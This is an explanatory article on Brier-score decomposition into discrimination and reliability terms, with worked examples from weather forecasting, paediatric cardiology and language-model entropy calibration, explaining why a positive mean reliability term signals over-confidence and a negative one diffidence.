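# Discrimination and reliability scores for expert probability judgements, and how they show over-confidence or diffidence

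## Probability judgements and the Brier score

A cardiologist might say that a newborn with a certain heart defect has a 35% chance of grunting, or a forecaster might give rain a 70% chance. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a penalty. The average penalty has two parts, called the discrimination and reliability scores. The discrimination score reflects how uncertain the expert claimed to be, and the reliability score reflects how far events departed from the stated probabilities. The average reliability score can be positive or negative. Statisticians interpret a positive average as over-confidence, meaning that the probabilities were too near 0 or 1, and a negative average as diffidence, meaning that they were not extreme enough.

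This penalty is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is now also used outside weather forecasting. The public forecasting tournament Good Judgement Open scores its entrants with it, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models' forecasts of 1,367 real events in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*.

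### What a stated probability claims

Uncertainty expressed in words is easy to misread. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military staff put the chance of success at 30%, but in the report that reached President Kennedy this became "a fair chance". The statistician David Spiegelhalter (2024) tells this story in *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* to warn about expressing uncertainty in words. But numerical probabilities are hard to check. Anyone can check a temperature forecast against a thermometer, but no instrument measures the probability of rain, and an observer can record only whether it rained.

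Subjectivists treat a probability as a degree of belief, with no correct value in the world to compare it with. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) starts from this view. Spiegelhalter's favourite definition still allows a check, because a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain places today among all the occasions on which he or she says 70%, and expects rain on 70% of them.

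A single dry day therefore doesn't prove the forecaster wrong, since the forecast allowed for three dry days in ten, but the record over many days can. Lichtenstein and colleagues imagine a judge who assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 turn out to be true. If 0.7 were right, about 7,000 would be true, and chance would rarely move that total by more than a hundred. Smaller samples are less conclusive. If ten independent events each have a 0.7 chance of happening, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time, so a poor run of ten is weak evidence against the judge. With a hundred such events, fifty or fewer will happen less than once in 10,000 tries. A single case can prove an expert wrong only if the expert gave a probability of 0 to something that happened or 1 to something that didn't.

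### The Brier score

Take a yes/no event first. Write p for the stated probability, and let e be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is

B = (p − e)².

A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 gets a Brier score of 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

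A score of 0.25 is a useful benchmark, and people sometimes do worse. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) reports a study in which 38 volunteers from two Michigan universities gave probabilities for the results of 20 college basketball games. Their average score was 0.2527, and fifteen of them scored worse than 0.25. The home team won 65% of the games, so anyone who had said 0.65 for every home team would have scored 0.2275, and nine of the volunteers did better than that.

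For a question with several possible answers the expert gives each answer i a probability pᵢ, and the probabilities add up to 1. The outcome eᵢ is 1 for the answer that proves true and 0 for the rest. The score becomes

B = ½ Σ (pᵢ − eᵢ)².

The factor of one half keeps the score between 0 and 1. It also makes the two definitions agree when there are only two answers, because the gaps on "yes" and "no" are then equal in size and half the sum of their squares is (p − e)².

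Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (1989) give an example of this in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*. Three paediatric cardiologists had judged how newborns with aortic stenosis, a narrowing at the outlet of the heart, would present. Given five possible main problems, they assigned nearly all the probability to heart failure and a little to a heart murmur without other symptoms. One baby in the follow-up data had the murmur.

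| Main problem | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.954 | 0 | 0.9101 |
| Murmur without symptoms | 0.046 | 1 | 0.9101 |
| Cyanosis, arrhythmia or other | 0 each | 0 | 0 |

Half the sum of the squared gaps is 0.9101, close to the worst possible score. If the baby had come in with heart failure, the same judgement would have scored 0.0021.

Scores in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, are twice as large, because the original formula lacks the one half and runs from 0 to 2. Brier's example of ten rain forecasts has a score of 0.19, which is 0.095 on the halved scale above. A forecaster who knew only that it would rain on three of the ten occasions, and so said 0.3 every time, would have scored 0.21 on the halved scale.

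### Why the honest answer costs least

Under many older verification systems, forecasters could score better by studying the scoring formula than by studying the weather, so they might forecast something other than what they expected. Brier called this "hedging" and wanted a score that would not reward it. A scoring rule is proper if experts minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if any other answer raises that expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this property, in 1956.

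The proof for a yes/no event takes one line. Suppose the expert believes the probability is q and says p. By the expert's own lights the penalty will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The expert's choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q. The remaining term, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on the same result.

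Absolute error, |p − e|, fails this test because it rewards experts for exaggerating, which makes it a poor choice for studying over-confidence. If an expert believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Spiegelhalter and colleagues point out that Zagoria and Reggia nonetheless used absolute error in 1983.

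The best-known proper alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to whatever happened. It has no upper limit, and if even one event occurs that the expert had given zero probability, the average score is infinite, however good the other judgements were. Yates preferred the Brier score for that reason. The choice matters because two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, as Waghmare and Ziegel warn, and more data will not settle the disagreement.

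A proper scoring rule removes a motive for misreporting beliefs but does not improve the beliefs themselves, so an over-confident expert who answers honestly will still give over-confident answers. Yates quotes the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman as saying that one common bias in probability judgements persists when judges work under proper scoring rules.

### The calibration curve

The oldest way to look for such a fault is to plot a calibration curve, which meteorologists call a reliability diagram. An analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability, works out how often the event happened in each group, and plots that frequency against the stated probability. If it rains on 30% of the days given a 0.3 probability of rain and on 60% of the days given 0.6, the points lie on the diagonal and the forecaster is well calibrated. A point lies below the diagonal if the event happened less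 often than the forecaster said, and above it if the event happened more often.

Brier printed an early table of this kind, which grouped 85 rain forecasts into five probability bands. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 0.20 and only half of those at 0.80 or above. The forecaster could evidently tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but the high probabilities were much too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

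A forecaster can get a good curve without knowing anything about any particular day. One who said 0.3 on all ten of Brier's occasions would have had a curve with a single point, exactly on the diagonal. Brier wrote that a reader also needs to know how often the forecaster used each probability, since forecasts near 0 and 1 are generally the most useful.

### Two experts with the same score

The Brier score combines calibration with the willingness to commit oneself, so a single average is hard to interpret. Suppose one expert faces 100 events that are little more predictable than coin tosses, says 0.6 each time, and 60 of them happen. The average score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, and nobody could have done better without further information. A second expert faces 100 events with clear warning signs, declares each one certain or impossible, and is wrong 24 times, which also gives an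 average of 0.24. A colleague who read the same signs properly, said 0.95 for the more likely outcome each time, and was right 95 times would have scored 0.0475.

The average score can even rank people in the wrong order. Yates describes two diagnosticians with scores of 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. The disease was present in 10% of the first one's patients and 45% of the second one's. Stating those base rates for every patient would have scored 0.09 and 0.2475, so the first diagnostician did worse than the base rate and the second did better.

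Spiegelhalter and colleagues had the same problem with their cardiologists. When a disease presents differently from baby to baby, even doctors who understand it well will give many probabilities near 0.5 and so score poorly. The researchers wanted to grade the doctors' judgement separately from how clearly the disease presents.

### How meteorology and medicine split the score

Weather forecasters were the first to score probability judgements. Explicit uncertainty in forecasts is usually dated to the work of W. E. Cooke in 1906, though Murphy (1998), in *The Early History of Probability Forecasts*, reports that some of the reasoning is older. Sanders (1963), in *On Subjective Probability Forecasting*, described the forecaster's work as two tasks: sorting occasions into classes from least to most likely, and then labelling each class with a number. He showed that the Brier score is the sum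 of a measure of the sorting and a measure of the labelling. The sorting measure is small when the occasions in each class nearly all turn out the same way, and the labelling measure is small when the labels match the observed frequencies.

Yates gives an example that shows why sorting and labelling should be scored separately. When market analyst A gives a stock a 20% or a 70% chance of rising, it rises 20% or 70% of the time. When analyst B says 20%, the stock always rises, and when B says 70%, it never does. If both analysts use the two numbers equally often, A's Brier score is 0.185 and B's is much worse, at 0.565. Yet an investor should hire B and do the opposite of what B's numbers suggest, because B perfectly separates the stocks that rise from those that don't, and wrong labels are easier to fix than poor sorting.

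Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split Sanders's sorting part into two terms, the uncertainty inherent in the events and the forecaster's success in telling them apart, which Murphy called resolution. The labelling part, which Murphy called reliability, is the third term. This three-term split became standard in meteorology, and *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) traces it back to Sanders. Later decompositions include one by Yates that uses variances and a covariance and does not require grouping the forecasts. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Vieira, 2026) presents several decompositions in one notation.

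In medicine, Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard took a different approach from the meteorologists while working on computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain. Their paper *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis* (1978) cited Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), which found that American weather forecasters could state probabilities reliably, but it treated reliability as a hypothesis to test statistically. The hypothesis was perfect reliability, meaning that diagnoses given a probability of 90% prove right nine times in ten on average. They then looked for particular departures from it, including over-confident diagnoses and a tendency to over-diagnose common diseases. In another part of the series, Hilden and colleagues argued for using proper scoring rules in diagnosis and distinguished reliability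 from sharpness and from the ability to discriminate.

The hypothesis of perfect reliability gives a second way to split the score. Sanders and Murphy compared stated probabilities with the frequencies observed in groups of forecasts. Under the hypothesis, each forecast implies an expected penalty, which an analyst can subtract from the penalty the expert actually received without grouping the forecasts. Spiegelhalter and colleagues took this method from Hilden and colleagues and applied it to the judgements of their three cardiologists.

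## Splitting the score into what was claimed and what went differently

A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance is also predicting their average penalty. The Brier score will be 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so if 70% is exactly right, the penalty will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. This expected penalty is the discrimination term, D. The reliability term, R, is the actual score, B, minus D. R is therefore 0.09 − 0.21 = −0.12 on a wet day and 0.49 − 0.21 = 0.28 on a dry day.

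### Deriving D and R

For a question with several possible answers, start from the definition of the Brier score, B = ½ Σ (pᵢ − eᵢ)², and multiply out the square:

B = ½ (Σpᵢ² − 2Σpᵢeᵢ + Σeᵢ²).

One of the outcomes eᵢ is 1 and the rest are 0, so Σeᵢ² = 1. For the same reason Σpᵢeᵢ is just the probability that the expert gave to the answer that proved true. Call that probability p_r. Then

B = ½ (1 − 2p_r + Σpᵢ²).

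The 1989 paper contains a misprint. Spiegelhalter and colleagues first expand the score as ½ (2 − p_r + Σpᵢ²), which can exceed 1, but their later derivation uses the correct form.

Only p_r depends on what happens, because the expert's answer already settles Σpᵢ². Now suppose that the expert's probabilities are perfectly reliable. Answer i then proves true with probability pᵢ, and when it does, p_r equals pᵢ. The expected value of p_r is therefore Σpᵢ × pᵢ, or Σpᵢ². Putting this in place of p_r gives the expected score:

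D = ½ (1 − 2Σpᵢ² + Σpᵢ²) = ½ (1 − Σpᵢ²).

Subtracting D from B leaves

R = ½ (1 − 2p_r + Σpᵢ²) − ½ (1 − Σpᵢ²) = Σpᵢ² − p_r.

R measures how far p_r, the probability experts placed on the true answer, falls short of Σpᵢ², the probability they should expect to have placed on it if they trust their own numbers. Under perfect reliability the two are equal on average, so R has an expected value of zero whatever the forecast was.

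The case of the newborn with aortic stenosis and a heart murmur illustrates the arithmetic. The cardiologists assigned probabilities of (0, 0.954, 0.046, 0, 0) to the five possible answers, and the third was correct.

- Σpᵢ² = 0.954² + 0.046² = 0.912
- D = ½ (1 − 0.912) = 0.044
- R = 0.912 − 0.046 = 0.866
- B = 0.044 + 0.866 = 0.910

The cardiologists' probabilities implied an average penalty of 0.044, and the penalty for this baby was about twenty times as large. (The misprinted formula would have given 1.43.) But the same probabilities also implied that there would be about one such baby in 22. A baby with heart failure, the presentation they thought most likely, would have given R = 0.912 − 0.954 = −0.042. Weighted by the stated probabilities, the frequent small negative values of R and the rare large positive ones cancel, since 0.954 × 0.042 and 0.046 × 0.866 both come to 0.040.

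R is lopsided in general. On a yes/no question it can reach 1, when an expert is certain and wrong, but it can't fall below −0.125, which an expert gets by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.75. A confident expert with a short record may therefore have a slightly negative average only because they haven't yet had one of the rare misses that raise it sharply.

### The formula for yes/no events

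With only two answers the probabilities are p and 1 − p, and the sum of their squares is 1 − 2p(1 − p). The discrimination term becomes

D = p(1 − p),

which is largest, at 0.25, when the expert says 0.5, and falls to 0 when the expert claims certainty. For the reliability term, subtract p(1 − p) from (p − e)². Because e is either 0 or 1, e² is the same as e, and the result factorises:

R = 2p² − p − 2pe + e = (2p − 1)(p − e).

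The first bracket is a weight, and the second is the gap between forecast and outcome. The weight is 0.2 for a forecast of 0.6, 0.8 for a forecast of 0.9 and 1 for a forecast of 1, so a gap counts for more when the expert's forecast is bolder. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes this extra sensitivity near 0 and 1 as an advantage of Spiegelhalter's test, which is based on R, because poor calibration does the most harm there.

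The drawback is that a forecast of exactly 0.5 gets no weight. An expert who says 0.5 a hundred times has D = 0.25 and B = 0.25 each time, so R is zero even if all hundred events happen. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) describe this as a blind spot in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*.

Medical statisticians use the same split under other names. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* credits it to Blattenberger and Lad as well as to Spiegelhalter, and calls R the calibration component and D the refinement component. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, use the split to show that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a positive Brier score, because D remains. Researchers who treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration are therefore making a mistake, though a common one.

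### A hundred forecasts

A single R gives little information, but the split becomes useful when an analyst averages it over many forecasts. For example, an expert might make 100 yes/no forecasts. The expert gives a probability of 0.9 to 40 events, and 32 of them happen. The expert gives 0.6 to another 20, of which 12 happen, and 0.1 to the last 40, of which 8 happen.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events implied | Events observed | Mean B | Mean D | Mean R |
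|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 32 | 0.170 | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 8 | 0.170 | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| All | 100 | 52 | 52 | 0.184 | 0.120 | 0.064 |

In the top row, the 32 forecasts for events that happened scored 0.01 each, and the 8 for events that didn't scored 0.81 each. The total is 6.8, or 0.17 per forecast, compared with the 0.09 implied by the forecasts. The row for 0.1 has the same scores with the outcomes reversed. Across both rows, the 64 forecasts that came out the expected way each contributed −0.08 to the sum of R, and the 16 that came out the other way each contributed 0.72. These contributions add up to 6.4, or 0.064 per forecast over all 100 forecasts.

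The forecasts of 0.6 have the worst Brier score in the table but the best reliability. Their whole penalty comes from uncertainty that the expert declared, and events happened at the rate forecast. A simple count would not have shown the problem with the bold forecasts. The expert's probabilities implied 52 events and 52 happened, because the missing events in the top row offset the extra ones in the bottom row. The mean R of 0.064 does show the problem, and statisticians read a positive value as over-confidence.

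### No outcome enters D

An analyst can calculate D as soon as the expert makes the forecasts, before the outcomes are known. Zhu and colleagues show that when forecasts are known to be well calibrated, the average expected penalty estimates the long-run score more precisely than the average actual penalty, which also varies with chance in the outcomes. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* uses D to estimate how much accuracy a medical risk model loses when one of its inputs contains measurement error, but warns that real models are hardly ever perfectly calibrated.

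This is a serious limitation when judging experts, because an expert can get a good discrimination score by asserting certainty. Suppose the expert in the table had sorted the 100 occasions into the same three groups, with the same outcomes, but had given the groups different probabilities.

| Numbers attached to the three groups | Mean B | Mean D | Mean R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.000 |
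| 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.120 | 0.064 |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.208 | 0.048 | 0.160 |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, D improves by almost three quarters while the Brier score gets worse. The expert's ability to tell events from non-events doesn't change. Zhu and colleagues call this ability discrimination, as is usual in medical statistics. The common measure of it is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. The area is 0.79 in all three rows because it depends only on the order of the forecasts.

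Yates's two market analysts both use 20% and 70% equally often, so they have the same D, or discrimination score, of 0.185. The mean R is zero for analyst A, who is well calibrated, and 0.38 for analyst B, whose probabilities are the wrong way round. D is the same for both even though B is much better at separating rising stocks from falling ones.

The name is therefore unfortunate. In 1989 Spiegelhalter and colleagues spoke of "lack of discrimination" and explained it in terms of how far the assessments lie from 0% and 100%. Hilden and colleagues had used "discriminatory ability" for the agreement between predictions and actual outcomes, which is closer to what the whole score measures. The nearest standard term for what D captures is sharpness, which *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines as the concentration of the forecast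 distributions. Sharpness in this sense is a property of the forecasts alone, whereas calibration is a joint property of forecasts and events. However, some meteorologists use "sharpness" for Murphy's resolution, which does depend on outcomes.

Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, so R has to be checked before D is interpreted. If two experts answered the same questions and both have a mean R close to zero, the one with the lower D has the better Brier score and probably knows more. If R is large, a low D is part of the problem. When the questions differ, a high D may be appropriate, as it is for a heart disease that varies from baby to baby. Spiegelhalter and colleagues thought reliability more important than discrimination for describing how a disease presents.

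The meteorologists' way of splitting the score avoids this problem by using the outcomes earlier. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2009) starts from the frequencies with which events follow each forecast, and calculates the penalty that someone who had stated those frequencies would expect. For the 100 forecasts, this penalty is 0.176 (first row of the table above), while the expert's D is 0.120. D is lower because it is calculated as if the expert's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 were correct.

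Gollakota and colleagues give another reason not to dismiss D. They ask when an outsider can predict a forecaster's penalties better than the forecaster's own probabilities do. An outsider who sees only the stated probabilities can do substantially better than D only if the forecasts are miscalibrated, and doing so shows where the miscalibration is. In the example, someone who noticed that forecasts of 0.9 received an average penalty of 0.17, not 0.09, would predict the penalties better than the expert's own probabilities do, and would have found the over-confidence. An outsider with extra information, such as a patient's medical history, may beat D even when the forecasts are well calibrated overall, but the forecasts are then miscalibrated within some group of patients identified by that information.

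### The same subtraction for other scores

The same argument works for any proper score, not just the Brier score. The expected penalty under perfect reliability is the sum of the penalties for each possible answer, each weighted by the probability the expert gave to that answer. Subtracting it from the actual penalty gives a reliability term whose expected value is zero if the expert is perfectly reliable. Bröcker calls the expected penalty "entropy" for any proper score.

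For yes/no events there is a general formula, which Gollakota and colleagues take from earlier work on scoring rules. If H(p) is the expected penalty for a forecast p, and H′(p) is the slope of H at p, then

penalty = H(p) + (e − p) H′(p).

H(p) is the discrimination term and the rest is the reliability term. With the Brier score, H(p) is p(1 − p) and its slope is 1 − 2p, which gives the R derived above. The slope also equals the penalty if the event happens minus the penalty if it doesn't. A blind spot therefore occurs wherever the two penalties are equal, because the expert then knows the score in advance.

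A panel that pools its opinions will tend to look less certain than its members. This is because H always curves downwards, so the average of several forecasts has a D at least as high as the average of their individual Ds. If one expert says 0.9 and another says 0.1, each has a D of 0.09, but their average forecast of 0.5 has a D of 0.25.

For the logarithmic score the penalty is −log p_r. Its expected value, −Σpᵢ log pᵢ, is the entropy of information theory, which is zero for a certain forecast and largest when all answers are equally likely. The reliability term is the difference:

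R (logarithmic) = −log p_r − (−Σpᵢ log pᵢ).

Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, used this version to monitor a program for diagnosing "blue" babies, whose blood carries too little oxygen. For the first baby in the records who had suffered asphyxia at birth, the program gave six possible diseases probabilities of 0.196, 0.295, 0.263, 0.147, 0.049 and 0.049, with an entropy of 1.609 in natural logarithms. The baby turned out to have the disease given 0.196, so the penalty was 1.628. The outcome was almost exactly as surprising as the program's probabilities implied, and R was only 0.019. The second such baby had a disease to which the program had given a low probability, and the penalty was 3.281. Since the entropy of a forecast over six diseases cannot exceed log 6, or 1.79, R was at least 1.49.

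For the 100 forecasts, the logarithmic score gives an average penalty of 0.57 and an average entropy of 0.39, so the mean R is 0.18. This has the same sign as the Brier version, but the two are on different scales, so their sizes aren't comparable. The scores also differ when something an expert ruled out happens. If the baby with aortic stenosis had come in with cyanosis, which the cardiologists gave a probability of 0, the Brier version of R would have been 0.912 and the logarithmic version infinite.

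The logarithmic score has the same blind spot as the Brier score, at 0.5, because both treat yes and no alike. The weighted Brier scores that Zhu and colleagues designed for medical decisions move it. A doctor treats patients whose predicted risk is above some cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to treat a healthy one. The ordinary Brier score gives equal weight to every cut-off between 0 and 1. One of the weighted scores concentrates the weight around a cut-off of 1/8, which is right when missing a sick patient is seven times as bad as treating a healthy one. The same subtraction works for this score, but R is now always zero at a forecast of about 0.30. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several scores with different blind spots, so that a fault that doesn't show up in one will show up in another.

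### Entropy calibration in language models

Researchers on language models arrived at the logarithmic version in their own way. A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing a next token, a word or part of a word, according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. It therefore gives a probability to any passage, so an analyst can score it on human text. The average of −log p over human text is the model's log loss, the penalty it incurs. The average of −log p over text the model generates is its entropy, the penalty it would incur if human text followed its probabilities exactly.

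*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) compared a model's log loss with its entropy. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) call a model entropy calibrated if the two are equal. Log loss minus entropy is the mean of the logarithmic R, with each passage counting as one forecast. Cao and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their positive values correspond to a negative mean R.

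They measured the gap in four families of openly available models, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, using Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Before any training to follow instructions, the models had too much entropy, which is diffidence in the terms used here. The gap widened as the generated text grew longer. Larger models did moderately better on code but hardly better on ordinary text. Part of the cause is that a model generating text bases each prediction on its own earlier choices, whereas a model scored on human writing bases each prediction on words a person chose. One odd word in generated text makes the next more likely to be odd, so errors accumulate.

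A common remedy is to lower the "temperature" setting, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Cao and colleagues found that this can bring entropy into line with log loss, and so bring the mean R to zero, a perfect reliability score. But it also raised the log loss, which is the model's average penalty on human text. Instruction training had a similar effect in most of the model families, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. In Llama 3, however, the gap between entropy and log loss seemed to grow, and the researchers suspected a fault in how the software split the text into tokens.

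## Why a positive mean signals over-confidence and a negative one diffidence

Spiegelhalter and colleagues state without proof that a positive mean R signals over-confidence and a negative one diffidence. For yes/no events the proof is short, and it also shows when the rule misleads.

### The sign of the mean

Take all the events to which an expert gave the same probability p, and let f be the fraction of them that happened. Each forecast has R = (2p − 1)(p − e). Averaging over the group replaces e with f, so

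mean R = (2p − 1)(p − f).

If p is above one half, the first bracket is positive, so mean R is positive when the events happened less often than the expert said and negative when they happened more often. If p is below one half, the first bracket is negative and the signs swap. In both cases, mean R is negative exactly when f is on the same side of one half as p but further from it, which means the expert could have been bolder. Mean R is positive when f is closer to one half than p is, or on the other side of it.

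Suppose an expert gives each of ten events a probability of 0.9. If seven happen, mean R is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If all ten happen, it is 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08. If the expert instead gives each event a probability of 0.1, mean R is 0.16 when three happen and −0.08 when none do.

Psychologists use the word "over-confidence" in much the same way. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, describe an over-confident calibration curve for people who can answer anywhere between 0 and 1. It runs below the diagonal for probabilities above 0.5 and above the diagonal for those below 0.5. Statements that people think likely to be true are true less often than they expect, and statements that they think likely to be false are false less often. R is positive in both halves of the curve.

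Mean R is also positive when f is on the opposite side of one half from p, as it was for Yates's market analyst B. Moving such forecasts closer to one half would be a poor remedy, because they are on the wrong side of it.

### What the mean says about a mixed record

A real record contains many different probabilities. Its mean R is the average of the mean R at each probability, weighted by the number of forecasts made at that probability. If the expert was too extreme at every probability, the overall mean is positive. But a positive mean does not show that the expert was over-confident throughout, because over-confidence at some probabilities may have outweighed diffidence at others.

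One interpretation holds for any mixture. Suppose an analyst moves every forecast towards or away from one half in the same proportion, replacing p with ½ + k(p − ½). A k of 1 changes nothing, a smaller k pulls the forecasts in, and a larger k pushes them out. Differentiating the Brier score with respect to k, at k = 1, gives

2(p − e)(p − ½) = (2p − 1)(p − e) = R.

Mean R is therefore the rate at which the average Brier score changes as the forecasts move away from one half. If it is positive, moving all the forecasts slightly towards one half would have lowered the average score, and if it is negative, moving them slightly further away would have lowered it. This is why the over-confident expert with 100 forecasts would have scored better by saying 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1.

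The same calculation works for questions with several answers, but the neutral point is then an equal probability for every answer. With five possible answers, an expert who gives each of them 0.2 has an R of zero whichever answer is correct. Giving 0.5 to a favourite and 0.125 to each of the others is a fairly bold forecast, and if the favourite is right only 40% of the time, mean R is 0.0375. On a yes/no question, a forecast of 0.5 always gives an R of zero.

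### Four hard cases

In the table below, the expert makes equal numbers of forecasts at each level.

| Stated probability | Fraction that happened | Mean R at each level | Overall mean R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.04 and −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.0096 | −0.0096 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0192 | 0.0192 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 1 | 0.08 and −0.08 | 0 |

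Mean R misses diffidence in forecasts of 0.5 and understates it in forecasts close to 0.5. An expert who says 0.55 about events that always happen is extremely diffident but has a mean R of −0.045. Another who says 0.75 about the same events is less diffident, yet has a mean R of −0.125, the lowest possible. The sign of a negative mean is therefore easier to interpret than its size.

The expert who says 0.7 and 0.3 over-predicts, overstating the chance of the event by ten percentage points every time. At 0.7 the expert is too sure that the event will happen, and at 0.3 not sure enough that it won't, so the two errors cancel in mean R. If an expert overstates every probability by the same amount c, mean R is c(2p̄ − 1), where p̄ is the average forecast. Over-prediction therefore raises mean R if the average forecast is above one half and lowers it if the average is below.

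The terms sound odd for rare risks. A doctor who warns of a 2% risk when only 1% of patients are harmed counts as diffident, though the warning might seem alarmist, because the doctor should have been surer that each patient would be safe. If 4% are harmed, the doctor was too sure of their safety and counts as over-confident. R is the same for an event and its opposite, so it doesn't matter whether the doctor states the risk as a 2% chance of harm or a 98% chance of safety. Over-prediction does depend on the wording, because overstating the chance of harm means understating the chance of safety.

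In the last row, the expert is over-confident at 0.9 and diffident at 0.6. The average Brier score is 0.165, as the expert's own probabilities imply, but it would have been 0.08 if the expert had said 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 1 instead of 0.6. A mean of zero therefore does not prove that the forecasts are reliable, even in a record so long that chance plays no part. It shows only that spreading out all the forecasts, or pulling them all in, would not have helped. An analyst who calculates R separately at each level will find both faults.

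### Over-extremity and over-prediction

*The Calibration of Expert Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Griffin, 2002) distinguishes several patterns of poor calibration. In over-prediction, all the judgements are higher than the corresponding frequencies, and in under-prediction all are lower. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) contrasts over-prediction with over-extremity, which makes the calibration curve flatter than the diagonal. A steeper curve indicates under-extremity.

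Some psychologists also use the term "over-confidence" when the whole curve lies below the diagonal. Ariely and colleagues object that this pattern is a bias towards calling statements true, and that the distinction matters if different mental processes produce the two patterns.

Mean R mixes the two faults, but simple algebra separates them. Write V for the variance of the forecasts, b for the slope of the straight line that best predicts outcomes from forecasts, and ē for the fraction of all the events that happened. Then

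mean R = 2V(1 − b) + (2p̄ − 1)(p̄ − ē).

The first term measures how over-extreme the forecasts are and is positive when the slope is below 1. The second term comes from over-prediction or under-prediction and is zero if the average forecast matches the overall frequency. In that case, mean R is positive exactly when the forecasts are too spread out.

For rare events the two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose a doctor divides patients into two equal groups and estimates their risks of illness at 1% and 20%, but the actual rates turn out to be 3% and 10%. The estimates differ by 19 points and the actual rates by only 7, which is severe over-extremity and contributes 0.0114 to mean R. The doctor also put the average risk at 10.5% when it was 6.5%, and this over-prediction contributes −0.0316. The overall mean is −0.0202, which would count as diffidence under the usual rule, even though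 the doctor greatly exaggerated the difference between the groups.

Åstebro and Koehler found this combination of faults at the Canadian Innovation Centre, where experts rated inventors' ideas on 37 attributes and combined the ratings by intuition. They compared the forecasts for 559 ideas with the actual outcomes. The experts ranked the ideas well, but their forecasts were both too extreme and too high.

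Their explanation is that people judge each case on its own features and neglect the class it belongs to. Because they neglect how common an outcome is, they over-predict rare outcomes and under-predict common ones. They also neglect how predictable it is, so their judgements are too extreme when the evidence is weak and not extreme enough when it is strong. Koehler, Brenner and Griffin found this pattern in experts at work, and Brenner and colleagues reproduced it in the laboratory. For an outcome that is both rare and hard to predict, the theory implies that neglecting its rarity usually lowers mean R, while neglecting its unpredictability raises it.

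Averaging the forecasts of well-calibrated people can also produce a negative mean R. Suppose two well-calibrated doctors examine different evidence about a condition that half the patients have, and each arrives at 0.8. If their evidence is independent given the patient's true state, the two findings together justify odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The average of their forecasts is still 0.8, so its mean R over such patients is about −0.085. Ariely and colleagues predicted that the average judgement of people with separate information would be a better guide to the truth but also more under-confident, and their data supported this.

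### Why R should not be a reward

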